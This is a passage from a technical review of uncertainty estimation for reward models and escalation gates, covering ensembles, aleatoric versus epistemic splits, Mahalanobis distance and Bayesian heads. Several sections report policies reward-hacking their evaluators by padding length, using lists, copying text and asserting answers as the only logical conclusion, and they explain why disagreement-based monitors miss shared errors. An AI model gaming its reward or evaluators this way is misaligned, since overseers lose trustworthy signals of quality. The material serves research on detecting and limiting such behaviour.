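| Overall error | 0 | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both tests. This is the best evidence for the split in any of these studies, and it concerns the estimate an escalation gate would use. The aleatoric estimate was consistent but not orthogonal, because it also changed when only the amount of data did. It usually fell as the training set grew in the experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, but it rose on CIFAR-10 in those by de Jong and colleagues. This may be because they trained for longer on smaller sets, which can make networks overconfident.

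The last column is the most relevant to reward models because its three networks, like the members of most reward-model ensembles, shared their pretraining (here on ImageNet) and differed only in fine-tuning. Their epistemic estimates were very small and followed label noise almost as closely as the aleatoric estimates did. The overall error was 0.545, which is worse than the 0.5 achievable without splitting the uncertainty. This was a single experiment with small image networks, but it fits what Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found for language models that separate late in training.

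De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure uncertainty across whole datasets. The average epistemic estimate could correctly ignore label noise even if the estimates for individual images were in the wrong order. Mucsányi and colleagues measured that order, which is closer to what a gate uses. The two ImageNet results are therefore compatible, and the favourable one does not show that a gate would pick the right judgments.

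### From simulated shapes to lung scans

In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested the split on image segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to each object. They began with simulated spheres and cubes, where they controlled both kinds of uncertainty. They used blurred edges and three simulated raters to create ambiguity, and new colours, shapes and positions to create unfamiliar images.

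Kahl and colleagues then used lung scans that four people had annotated, with nodules of a different texture or malignancy as the unfamiliar cases. A third dataset combined street scenes from a video game with photographs of real streets. They trained on the game scenes, swapped some of the labels at random to create ambiguity, and used the photographs as the unfamiliar images.

| Question | Wanted | Simulated shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
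|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do aleatoric scores follow label ambiguity? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Do epistemic scores follow it too? | No | No | Often | No |
| Do epistemic scores detect unfamiliar images? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do aleatoric scores detect them too? | No | Depends on ambiguity in the data | Partly | Mostly not |

The two kinds of uncertainty separated most clearly on the simulated shapes. The lung scans were the only one of the three datasets whose ambiguity came from real people. Annotators of those scans mostly disagreed about the edges of nodules, and epistemic scores often tracked that disagreement about as well as aleatoric scores did.

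A score can still be useful when the two parts separate poorly, because a gate uses it for only one purpose. Epistemic scores detected unfamiliar images better than the other scores in every dataset, and their advantage grew as the familiar images became more ambiguous. This favours the split for preference data, which contain many contested pairs. Total uncertainty was consistently above average at detecting failed segmentations of familiar images. Of the two parts, epistemic uncertainty did better on lung scans and aleatoric uncertainty did better on street scenes. A gate that escalated only on epistemic uncertainty would have missed many of the failures in the street scenes.

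### Questions with more than one right answer

Researchers have usually tested uncertainty scores for language models on questions with a single correct answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows why this makes the scores look good. It defines a model's true epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between the correct distribution of answers and the model's own distribution. If only one answer is correct, this divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer.

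For example, suppose annotators unanimously prefer one of two responses and the reward model's total uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The model then gives the preferred response a probability of at most 0.8, so the true epistemic uncertainty is at least −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits. A mutual information of 0.72 bits guarantees the same minimum, because mutual information never exceeds total uncertainty. A low value of either measure guarantees less, because it makes a large error unlikely only if the model's average loss is low. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model can raise that loss.

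The guarantee no longer holds when the judgment is ambiguous. Suppose annotators are evenly split between A and B, and half the models in an ensemble are certain of A while the other half are certain of B. Mutual information is then at its maximum, but the average prediction exactly matches the annotators' split, so the true epistemic uncertainty is zero.

To measure how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took 468 multi-answer questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and estimated each answer's probability from how often Wikipedia supports it. For "one princess in Frozen", Elsa gets 67% and Anna 33%. Estimates from another text collection were similar. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without instruction tuning, and used the three together as the ensemble.

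Each score below is the chance of correctly ranking two questions by true epistemic uncertainty, so guessing would score 0.5. TriviaQA represents questions with a single answer. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers from one model, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
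| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network trained on the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Mutual information fell from one of the best scores to no better than chance on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many uncertainty scores were even higher when the model was closer to the truth, because spreading probability over many answers is more accurate for such questions than favoring a few.

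The weakness is that the test treats the frequencies in Wikipedia as the correct distribution, but nobody has shown that an ideal language model would match them. A model that always answered "Anna" would never be wrong but would have a very large error on this measure. The results therefore concern how well a model matches a distribution, not whether its answers are acceptable. The measure makes more sense for preferences, because a reward model should give about 0.5 to a pair that divides annotators evenly.

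### Ambiguity can also hide uncertainty

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated two situations that both get called ambiguity. They had GPT-5 rewrite MAQA questions in three ways, and people checked the rewrites. One version had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one left out information needed to answer. This gave 539 questions of each type, which they used to test 16 uncertainty methods on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1.

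The score measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are dropped, where 0 is random dropping and 1 is perfect. The results are averages over the five models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (similarity of sampled answers, weighted by probability) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
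| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods got worse in both settings, but for opposite reasons. When several answers were acceptable, models spread their probability over them, so correct answers looked uncertain. For example, each of four equally good answers gets a probability of only 0.25. When a question was incomplete, the models almost never asked for clarification, but chose one interpretation and answered it consistently. These answers had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear questions.

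The second failure is a risk for judges. Zhang and colleagues found that some disagreements in preference data came from prompts that allowed several readings. A judge that settles on one reading could be confident about a pair that divides annotators, so its aleatoric and epistemic estimates would both be low. Goloburda and colleagues tested neither this case nor an ensemble's mutual information. All their methods give a single score, so their study shows that such scores mix different sources of uncertainty, but not how well a split would work.

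Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to correct the scores by estimating ambiguity separately. They trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions and used its output to decide how heavily to rely on uncertainty. With Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised semantic entropy's score from 0.421 to 0.513 on the same kind of scale. When they combined six uncertainty scores, the result rose only from 0.555 to 0.571. They chose the settings using the same questions on which they reported results, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

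One of the six scores was a form of mutual information designed to ignore ambiguity. It measures how much a model's earlier answers, when included in the prompt, influence its next one. Its result on AmbigQA was 0.014, no better than random.

### What changes with only two answers

A preference judgment has only two possible outcomes, so the probability of a correct answer can't be spread over dozens of alternatives. But this also makes the spread less useful for telling knowledge from guessing. On an open question, a language model that knows two valid answers might give each a probability of 0.5, while one that is guessing might spread its probability over ten. On a preference judgment, both situations give 0.5.

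Of these experiments, a small one by Staliūnaitė and colleagues is the closest to a preference judgment. It uses yes-or-no questions, some of which have conflicting evidence. Both answers to those were counted as correct, so a model could make errors only on the uncontested questions. The published accuracies imply that only 18 of the 100 test questions were uncontested, and that Qwen3-14B got 8 of them wrong. Supplying the true ambiguity labels raised the combined scores from 0.499 to 0.967 or higher, largely because those labels rule out the other 82 questions. The classifier's predicted labels raised the scores only to 0.577 at best.

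The same arithmetic applies to a reward model if either choice is acceptable on a contested pair. Knowing which pairs are contested would then be more useful than a better measure of total uncertainty. But ambiguity is hard to estimate. Even with over 10,000 labelled training questions, the ambiguity classifier reached an AUROC of only about 0.73 on AmbigQA.

The guarantee for unambiguous cases should carry over to prompts on which people would agree, such as mathematics problems with a known answer. For these prompts, high mutual information means that the average prediction gives the right response a probability well below 1. On matters of taste, it could mean the same, or the ensemble's average could match how people's preferences are split.

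Developers could also run de Jong and colleagues' two tests on their own reward models, and preference data allow a more precise version of the noise test. Suppose annotators agree on a group of pairs, and a developer replaces 20% of those labels with coin tosses. About 10% of the labels will be wrong, so the correct probability for the preferred response falls from 1 to 0.9. On new pairs of the same kind, the aleatoric estimate should rise to about 0.47 bits while the mutual information stays almost unchanged. If the mutual information also rises, a gate that uses it will send noisy but well-understood pairs to the expensive judge.

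## Do reward models disagree where they are wrong?

Averaging the scores from an ensemble of reward models might give a better reward than any one model, and the models' disagreement might show which judgments are wrong. These two claims often appear together, but a gate relies on the second, which can be false even when the first is true.

Suppose five reward models make independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance. Averaging their scores removes most of the error, but the spread of the scores is independent of the error that remains. Escalating the responses with the widest spread would therefore work no better than choosing responses at random. Disagreement helps identify errors when some responses are harder to score than others, provided the models do not all make the same errors.

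### The first tests

Gleave and Irving (2022) tested the second claim directly in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained an ensemble of reward models from a small language model, using human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each member started with a new random final layer and trained on a different random half of the comparisons. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities.

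They first used disagreement for active learning. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the human label for the one the ensemble disagreed on most, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

This failure had several possible causes. For instance, all the comparisons might have been about equally informative, so no method of choosing them would have helped. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew labels from it to train a new ensemble. They could then calculate the ensemble's error on each comparison as the KL divergence between its probabilities and the first model's.

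The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. If the two quantities were jointly normal, choosing the judgment with more disagreement would identify the worse of two about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ensemble's averaged probabilities were well calibrated on the human data, so the weakness was specifically in the spread of the members' predictions. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model. Larger ensembles and larger models raised the correlation only modestly.

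A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported much more encouraging results on the first claim. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. To measure it cheaply, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled the training pairs and later graded the policy's responses. The ensemble consisted of five much smaller reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds.

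### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the members' rewards R₁ to R_K into one:

mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, R_K

penalised mean: R̄ − λ · (variance of R₁, …, R_K)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues' version subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance. Doubling all the rewards doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so developers who subtract the variance would have to choose λ again whenever the scale of the rewards changes.

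Three invented responses show what the rules do:

| Response | Five rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools four models | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fools all five | 3 from each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the five models' rewards are averaged, a policy would prefer the response that four of them overrate to the decent one. Each of the other rules reverses that preference because the fifth model gives the overrated response a low score. None of the rules lowers the reward of the response that all five models overrate.

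In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules beat a single reward model. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean training labels and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, using the mean eventually led to overoptimisation, while using the minimum or the penalised mean did not, so taking disagreement into account helped beyond averaging alone.

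In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it alone. Combining either with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy did stop it, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that an ensemble of three heads on one shared model, which needs less compute, also reduced overoptimisation.

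The gold model makes these experiments repeatable, but they can't detect errors that the small models share with it. The errors that the experiments do detect are the ones an ensemble is most likely to catch.

### One formula behind the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from a single formula. It starts from the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. It then replaces the single reward for each response with a distribution p of plausible rewards, such as the scores from an ensemble.

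Next, they imagined an adversary who can swap p for a worse distribution Q, at a price of β times the KL divergence between the two. The policy receives the lowest total that the adversary can achieve:

r̃ = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)]

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling divides by Z, the average of e^(−r/β) under p. With this choice, the second term equals minus the average of r under Q, minus β log Z. The two averages cancel, leaving

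r̃ = −β log(average of e^(−r/β) under p)

This expression approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution, it exactly equals the penalised mean with λ = 1/(2β), which is the mean minus λ times the variance.

| Rule | Where it comes from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | β very large | Uncertainty about the reward can be ignored |
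| Minimum | β close to zero | The lowest score in the ensemble could be the right one |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | Normal distribution | Plausible rewards are spread symmetrically, without extreme values |

The rule that subtracts the standard deviation follows from a slightly different adversary, who faces a fixed limit instead of a penalty. If the limit is δ nats, the adversary can lower the mean of a normal distribution by √(2δ) standard deviations, so subtracting one standard deviation corresponds to a limit of half a nat.

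Assuming a normal distribution can produce large errors. For the response that four models overrate, with rewards of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the exact formula gives 1.78 and the variance version gives 1.80 when β is 10. When β is 0.1, the exact formula gives −1.84, but the variance version gives −18, far below any model's score.

A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members and normally distributed rewards, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members.

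Hahami and colleagues derive a second version that averages over the plausible rewards instead of guarding against the worst, and in that version uncertainty raises the effective reward. The penalty therefore comes from the decision to be cautious, and the derivation doesn't show that it is the only reasonable response to uncertainty. They also point out that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the model's actual epistemic uncertainty, but they ran no experiments to test this.

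### Twenty-five reward models and the errors they share

The experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues explain much of the difference between the early results. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks, and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five pretraining runs.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On Reddit summaries, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue.

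Reward models from the same pretraining run scored each other's chosen responses higher than models from other runs did, so disagreement among them would have been less likely to reveal a bad choice. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. Disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, particularly between models from different runs, so it gives some indication of whether a response is unfamiliar.

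More varied ensembles also chose better summaries. In best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining.

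Those three figures are for single models or plain averages. Penalising disagreement added little, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although the more cautious rules did slightly better for the smaller models on Reddit summaries. The gains from using several models therefore came mostly from averaging, and are weak evidence that the models disagree where they are wrong.

Reinforcement learning still produced responses that exploited the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such hacks:

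| Task | What the policy learned to do | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answer with lists | About 50% of answers, against 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Write more | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copy from the post | The longest sequence of characters shared with the post doubled |
| News summaries trained for factual accuracy | Write less | Length fell rapidly |
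| News summaries trained for factual accuracy | Leave out numbers | The share of summaries with numbers fell rapidly |

Some of these habits were weakly present in the preference data. Annotators slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and ones that copied more, and training greatly amplified both preferences. But lists were about as common among rejected dialogue answers as among preferred ones, so a simple check of the labels would not have predicted the first hack.

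Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the two responses have similar rewards, but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can push a policy into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors.

This could defeat a penalty on disagreement. Suppose five models have learned to add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points of reward for every extra hundred words. At 500 extra words, the average bonus is 5 points and the standard deviation is only 0.35. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves 93% of the bonus at any length, so longer answers always earn more reward. Subtracting half the variance would discourage longer answers, because variance grows with the square of the length, but only after 20,000 extra words.

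Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the ensemble's mean and on each member separately, then tracked features such as length, so the five hacks do not show exactly how much the reward models disagreed about each response. Only three of the five members, when used alone, raised the share of responses with lists to about 50%, so a penalty for disagreement might have slowed that hack. On news summaries, every member led the policy to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and ensembles improved the results only slightly.

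The choice of grader also affected how much hacking was visible. The most varied ensembles rarely showed signs of overoptimisation when the grader was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Grading with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, revealed more cases in which further training made responses worse.

### Better rewards or better warnings?

The more recent *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of small heads, an ensemble of adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian linear head. It trained each on three preference datasets, starting from models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and evaluated them on RewardBench.

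The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small heads on one dataset. The starting model's size and earlier training mattered most. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which could adjust how the model represented the text.

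The main score in this comparison combines accuracy with confidence. If a is the share of comparisons that a model gets right, then

score = C / [a + 0.2(1 − a)] − W / [(1 − a) + 0.2a]

where C is the share that are both confident and right, and W is the share that are both confident and wrong. The score rewards useful uncertainty estimates, but it also rewards accuracy alone. A model that is confident about everything, and so gives no warnings at all, scores 0.40 if it is 80% accurate and 0.62 if it is 90% accurate. A better starting model can therefore win partly because it makes fewer errors, without being better at identifying them. *RewardUQ* also reports the components separately, and starting from a trained reward model raised both overall accuracy and the share of confident, correct predictions.

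The score improved less and less as models grew. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence in larger models, and the share of confident errors did fall more slowly with size than the share of confident correct answers rose. The calibration results are less clear, because the smaller models were less certain on average but slightly overconfident when they were certain. A developer should therefore test the exact model a gate will use. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so its rankings may not carry over to responses from an optimised policy.

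Afrin and Shihab did test rewards under selection, though with small models. In one audit, they used panels of one to four reward models to choose from 32 responses, and another reward model to estimate true quality. The four-member panel was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent reward models. It overstated the quality of the chosen responses 33% less than a single model did for one policy and 46% less for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%, respectively.

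Reducing the number of inflated scores therefore did not improve the choices by as much. These percentages are only descriptive, because the audit used one particular single model as the baseline and its estimate of true quality had errors.

A second audit avoided both problems. Afrin and Shihab used GSM8K, school mathematics problems with known answers, and tried every panel that could be formed from five reward models. A very small policy wrote 32 answers to each problem. The panel of all five models chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

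They then compared different ways of combining the five models on 120 held-out problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of these problems. The published rates imply the following counts:

| Rule for choosing an answer | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, selected on other problems | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

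Only about 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so choosing at random would have found a correct answer for about four problems. All the rules did much better, but even the best missed 31 of the 44 problems that had a correct answer available. The penalty solved one more problem than the mean, which is far too small a difference to show that it helps. A test of this size could also have missed a modest benefit.

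Afrin and Shihab also ran a pilot that used disagreement to choose preference data for training a policy. With only three training runs for comparison, they could not tell whether this was better than, as good as or worse than the alternative. The pilot neither confirms nor overturns the negative active-learning result from 2022.

### What happens during longer training

Best-of-32 selection puts much less optimization pressure on a reward than a long training run does. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, even when the model was its own evaluator.

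With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and describe it as the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. Most of the four evaluators rewarded the same empty patterns of reasoning.

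This result is somewhat stronger evidence against ensembles than the failure of an ordinary average would be, because averaging logarithms already penalises disagreement. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.30, whereas the plain average of the probabilities is about 0.7. A single firm objection therefore lowered the reward sharply, but the policy still found answers that raised the reward. However, one of the four evaluators was the model in training, so its judgments could shift with the policy. Rentschler and Roberts also did not test a gate that dropped or escalated disputed answers.

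Correct answers from outside the panel helped much more than three extra opinions, as the proof about shared errors would suggest. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it fell only slightly.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) do find, in *Pessimism's Paradox*, that damage rises with disagreement among reward models. They first trained three copies of a policy on preference pairs, varying how closely each had to stay to its starting point. The "pessimism" in the title refers to this constraint, not to a penalty for disagreement. They then trained each copy further against three reward models and compared the growth in reward with accuracy on GSM8K.

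| Setting | Damage from reward hacking | Average disagreement | Distance from the reward models' training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least cautious | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
| Middle | 43.0 | 2.03 | in between |
| Most cautious | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

The most cautious policy suffered the most damage and had the highest disagreement between reward models, even though its responses were closest to the training data. Taken at face value, this suggests that disagreement is a better warning sign than distance from the training data.

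The evidence is weak, however. Three values fall into any given order by chance one time in six, and all the models came from one family. The measure of damage divides each reward by its starting value, which can produce enormous numbers when that value is close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues also take negative gaps between reward and accuracy to mean that the reward models were too generous, but by their definition a negative gap means the opposite. The table compares averages over whole training runs, across which disagreement rose by 16% and damage rose almost fivefold. A gate would have to pick out the bad judgments within one run, which this experiment did not test.

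## What does a distance-based score measure?

A distance-based score is high when an input's embedding lies far from those of the training data, and computing it requires only one trained model. The score depends mainly on which features of the input the model keeps in its embedding and how heavily the formula weights each direction in which embeddings can differ. The preference labels have little influence on it.

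### Mahalanobis distance

Embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the training embeddings have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. An input 10 units from the average is ordinary in the high-variance direction but extreme in the low-variance one. Plain distance is 10 in both cases. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing by the training data's own variance in each direction:

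MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new embedding, μ is the average training embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and the correlations between dimensions. The two inputs score 10²/100 = 1 and 10²/1 = 100. This form of the measure is a squared distance. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) also interpret the score as a rough measure of how improbable the embedding would be if the training embeddings followed a normal distribution.

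When the training data fall into classes, as in image classification, the usual method fits a normal distribution to each class, with separate averages but a shared covariance matrix. An input's score is its distance to the nearest class.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that directions that don't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs can dominate this score. They used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, to try to detect photographs from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 photographs were further away than the CIFAR-100 ones only in the 120 directions with the highest variance. The other directions added about the same amount to the scores of both sets, and the AUROC was 0.75.

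Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD₀(z)

MD_k is the distance to class k, and MD₀ is the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to the training data from all classes. The score is again the smallest value over the classes. This score raised the AUROC to 0.81.

A small example shows why subtraction helps. Two equally large classes are centred at −5 and 5 in one direction, with a variance of 1 within each class. Another 99 directions also have a variance of 1 but are unrelated to the class. An unfamiliar input at 0 in the first direction gets 25 points for lying between the classes. The other 99 directions add about 99 points to every input's score, give or take 14, so the 25 points are easy to miss. The background distribution is identical to the class distributions in those 99 directions, so subtracting MD₀ removes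 their contribution and leaves 25. An input at the centre of a class would score about −1.

However, the correction also discards novelty in any direction that does not separate the classes. If an input were 10 units from the average in one of the 99 other directions, both distances would increase by 100 and the relative distance would not change.

*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) shows that the relative distance closely tracks the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class, under a Bayesian model that always leaves some probability for an unseen class. The result requires many examples per class, class centres that are far apart compared with the spread within each class, and the same covariance in every class. In one vision model's embeddings of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the covariances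 differed by more than sampling error could explain.

The benefit of the relative version also depends on how developers trained the embeddings. Ren and colleagues reported these AUROCs for models before and after fine-tuning on the familiar data:

| Unfamiliar inputs | Pretrained, plain | Pretrained, relative | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (vision transformer) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
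| Requests outside a chatbot's range (BERT) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Genomic sequences (BERT) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning made the correction unnecessary for the photographs and the chatbot requests. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that did not help tell the classes apart.

Preference data have no obvious classes. If a developer fits one normal distribution to all the training responses, that distribution is identical to the background distribution, so the relative distance is zero for every input. The developer therefore has to define groups, such as preferred and rejected responses, or take the background from another dataset.

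### The Bayesian linear head

One of the four methods that *RewardUQ* compared is a distance-based score designed for reward models. The language model stays frozen, and the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, r = θᵀz. A limited set of labels leaves some uncertainty about the weights θ. Approximating that uncertainty with a normal distribution gives the uncertainty of a response's reward:

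u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

H = λI + sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. The constant λI comes from assuming, before training, that the weights are small. Each training pair adds to H in the direction in which its two responses differ, so H is large and u is small in directions that many pairs cover.

The full approximation multiplies each pair's term by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the preferred response. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving these factors out. They change whenever θ changes, so a developer who keeps adding labels would have to recompute the whole sum each time.

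Ignoring λ, the unweighted H is the number of pairs times the average outer product of their differences. The square of u is therefore a Mahalanobis distance from zero, divided by the number of pairs. The division matters for a gate with a fixed threshold because u shrinks as the dataset grows, while an ordinary Mahalanobis distance settles at a stable value.

The formula also works better for pairs than for single responses. The part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses, so it cancels in every training difference and adds nothing to H. A single response's u would then be high because of the prompt, even if the training data contained that prompt many times. Replacing z with the difference between the two embeddings removes the prompt's part, just as taking the gap between two rewards removes the arbitrary offset in an ensemble's rewards.

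### Flipping every label

Suppose someone reverses every preference in the training data. Each difference z⁺ − z⁻ changes sign, but its outer product does not, because two minus signs cancel:

(−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ

With fixed embeddings, flipping every preference label changes neither H nor the uncertainty of any response. The learned weights change sign, so the reward model now scores the worse response higher wherever it used to score the better one higher, with the same confidence. With the unweighted H, flipping any subset of the labels also leaves every uncertainty score unchanged, as does replacing all the labels with random ones.

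The score therefore records which directions the data covered. It contains no information about whether the reward learned in those directions is right.

For example, suppose an embedding has two dimensions, the first measuring length and the second measuring whether a response is in verse. In each of 99 training pairs, one response is one unit longer than the other, and no pair differs in the second dimension. With λ = 1, H is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The model has learned to add one point of reward for each unit of length. The table compares two responses with a short prose reply at (0, 0).

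| Response | Embedding | Extra reward | Uncertainty | Extra reward after flipping all labels | Uncertainty after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and evasive | (3, 0) | 3 | √(9/100) = 0.3 | −3 | 0.3 |
| Good answer in verse | (0, 1) | 0 | √(1/1) = 1 | 0 | 1 |

A lead of 3 points corresponds to a probability of 0.95, so the long reply is a small-scale version of test judgment 4. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the long reply's score and escalate the harmless verse. The long reply's uncertainty would exceed the verse's only if the reply were more than 10 units long. Restoring the factors p(1 − p) would not reverse the order. Each pair would count for about 0.2, so H would have an entry of about 20 instead of 100, and the long reply's uncertainty would be 0.66.

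With those factors restored, flipping every label still has no effect, because p(1 − p) is the same for p and 1 − p. Replacing the labels with coin tosses does have an effect, but it can unhelpfully lower the uncertainty. If the model had been confident about its training pairs, random labels would pull its predictions towards 0.5. Moving p from 0.95 to 0.5, for example, raises the factor from 0.0475 to 0.25, which increases H and so lowers the uncertainty.

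The formula is valid if the true reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under those assumptions, more pairs in a direction bring the learned weight closer to the true one, and the score measures the estimation error that remains. It leaves out errors that more data of the same kind would not reduce, such as a bias in the labels or an aspect of quality that the weighted sum cannot express.

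### The spectral-normalised Gaussian process

Xu and colleagues use a more flexible method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), to decide which judgments go to DeepSeek-R1. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP because ordinary classifiers can assign a probability close to 1 to a class even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. This happens because their confidence depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between classes. SNGP changes the hidden layers so that they roughly preserve distances between inputs, and the output layer so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

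The change to the hidden layers relies on residual connections. A residual block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction. Spectral normalisation limits how much g(x) can change when x changes. It finds the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if this factor exceeds a chosen bound. If g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, so it can bring two different inputs closer together but cannot map them to the same output.

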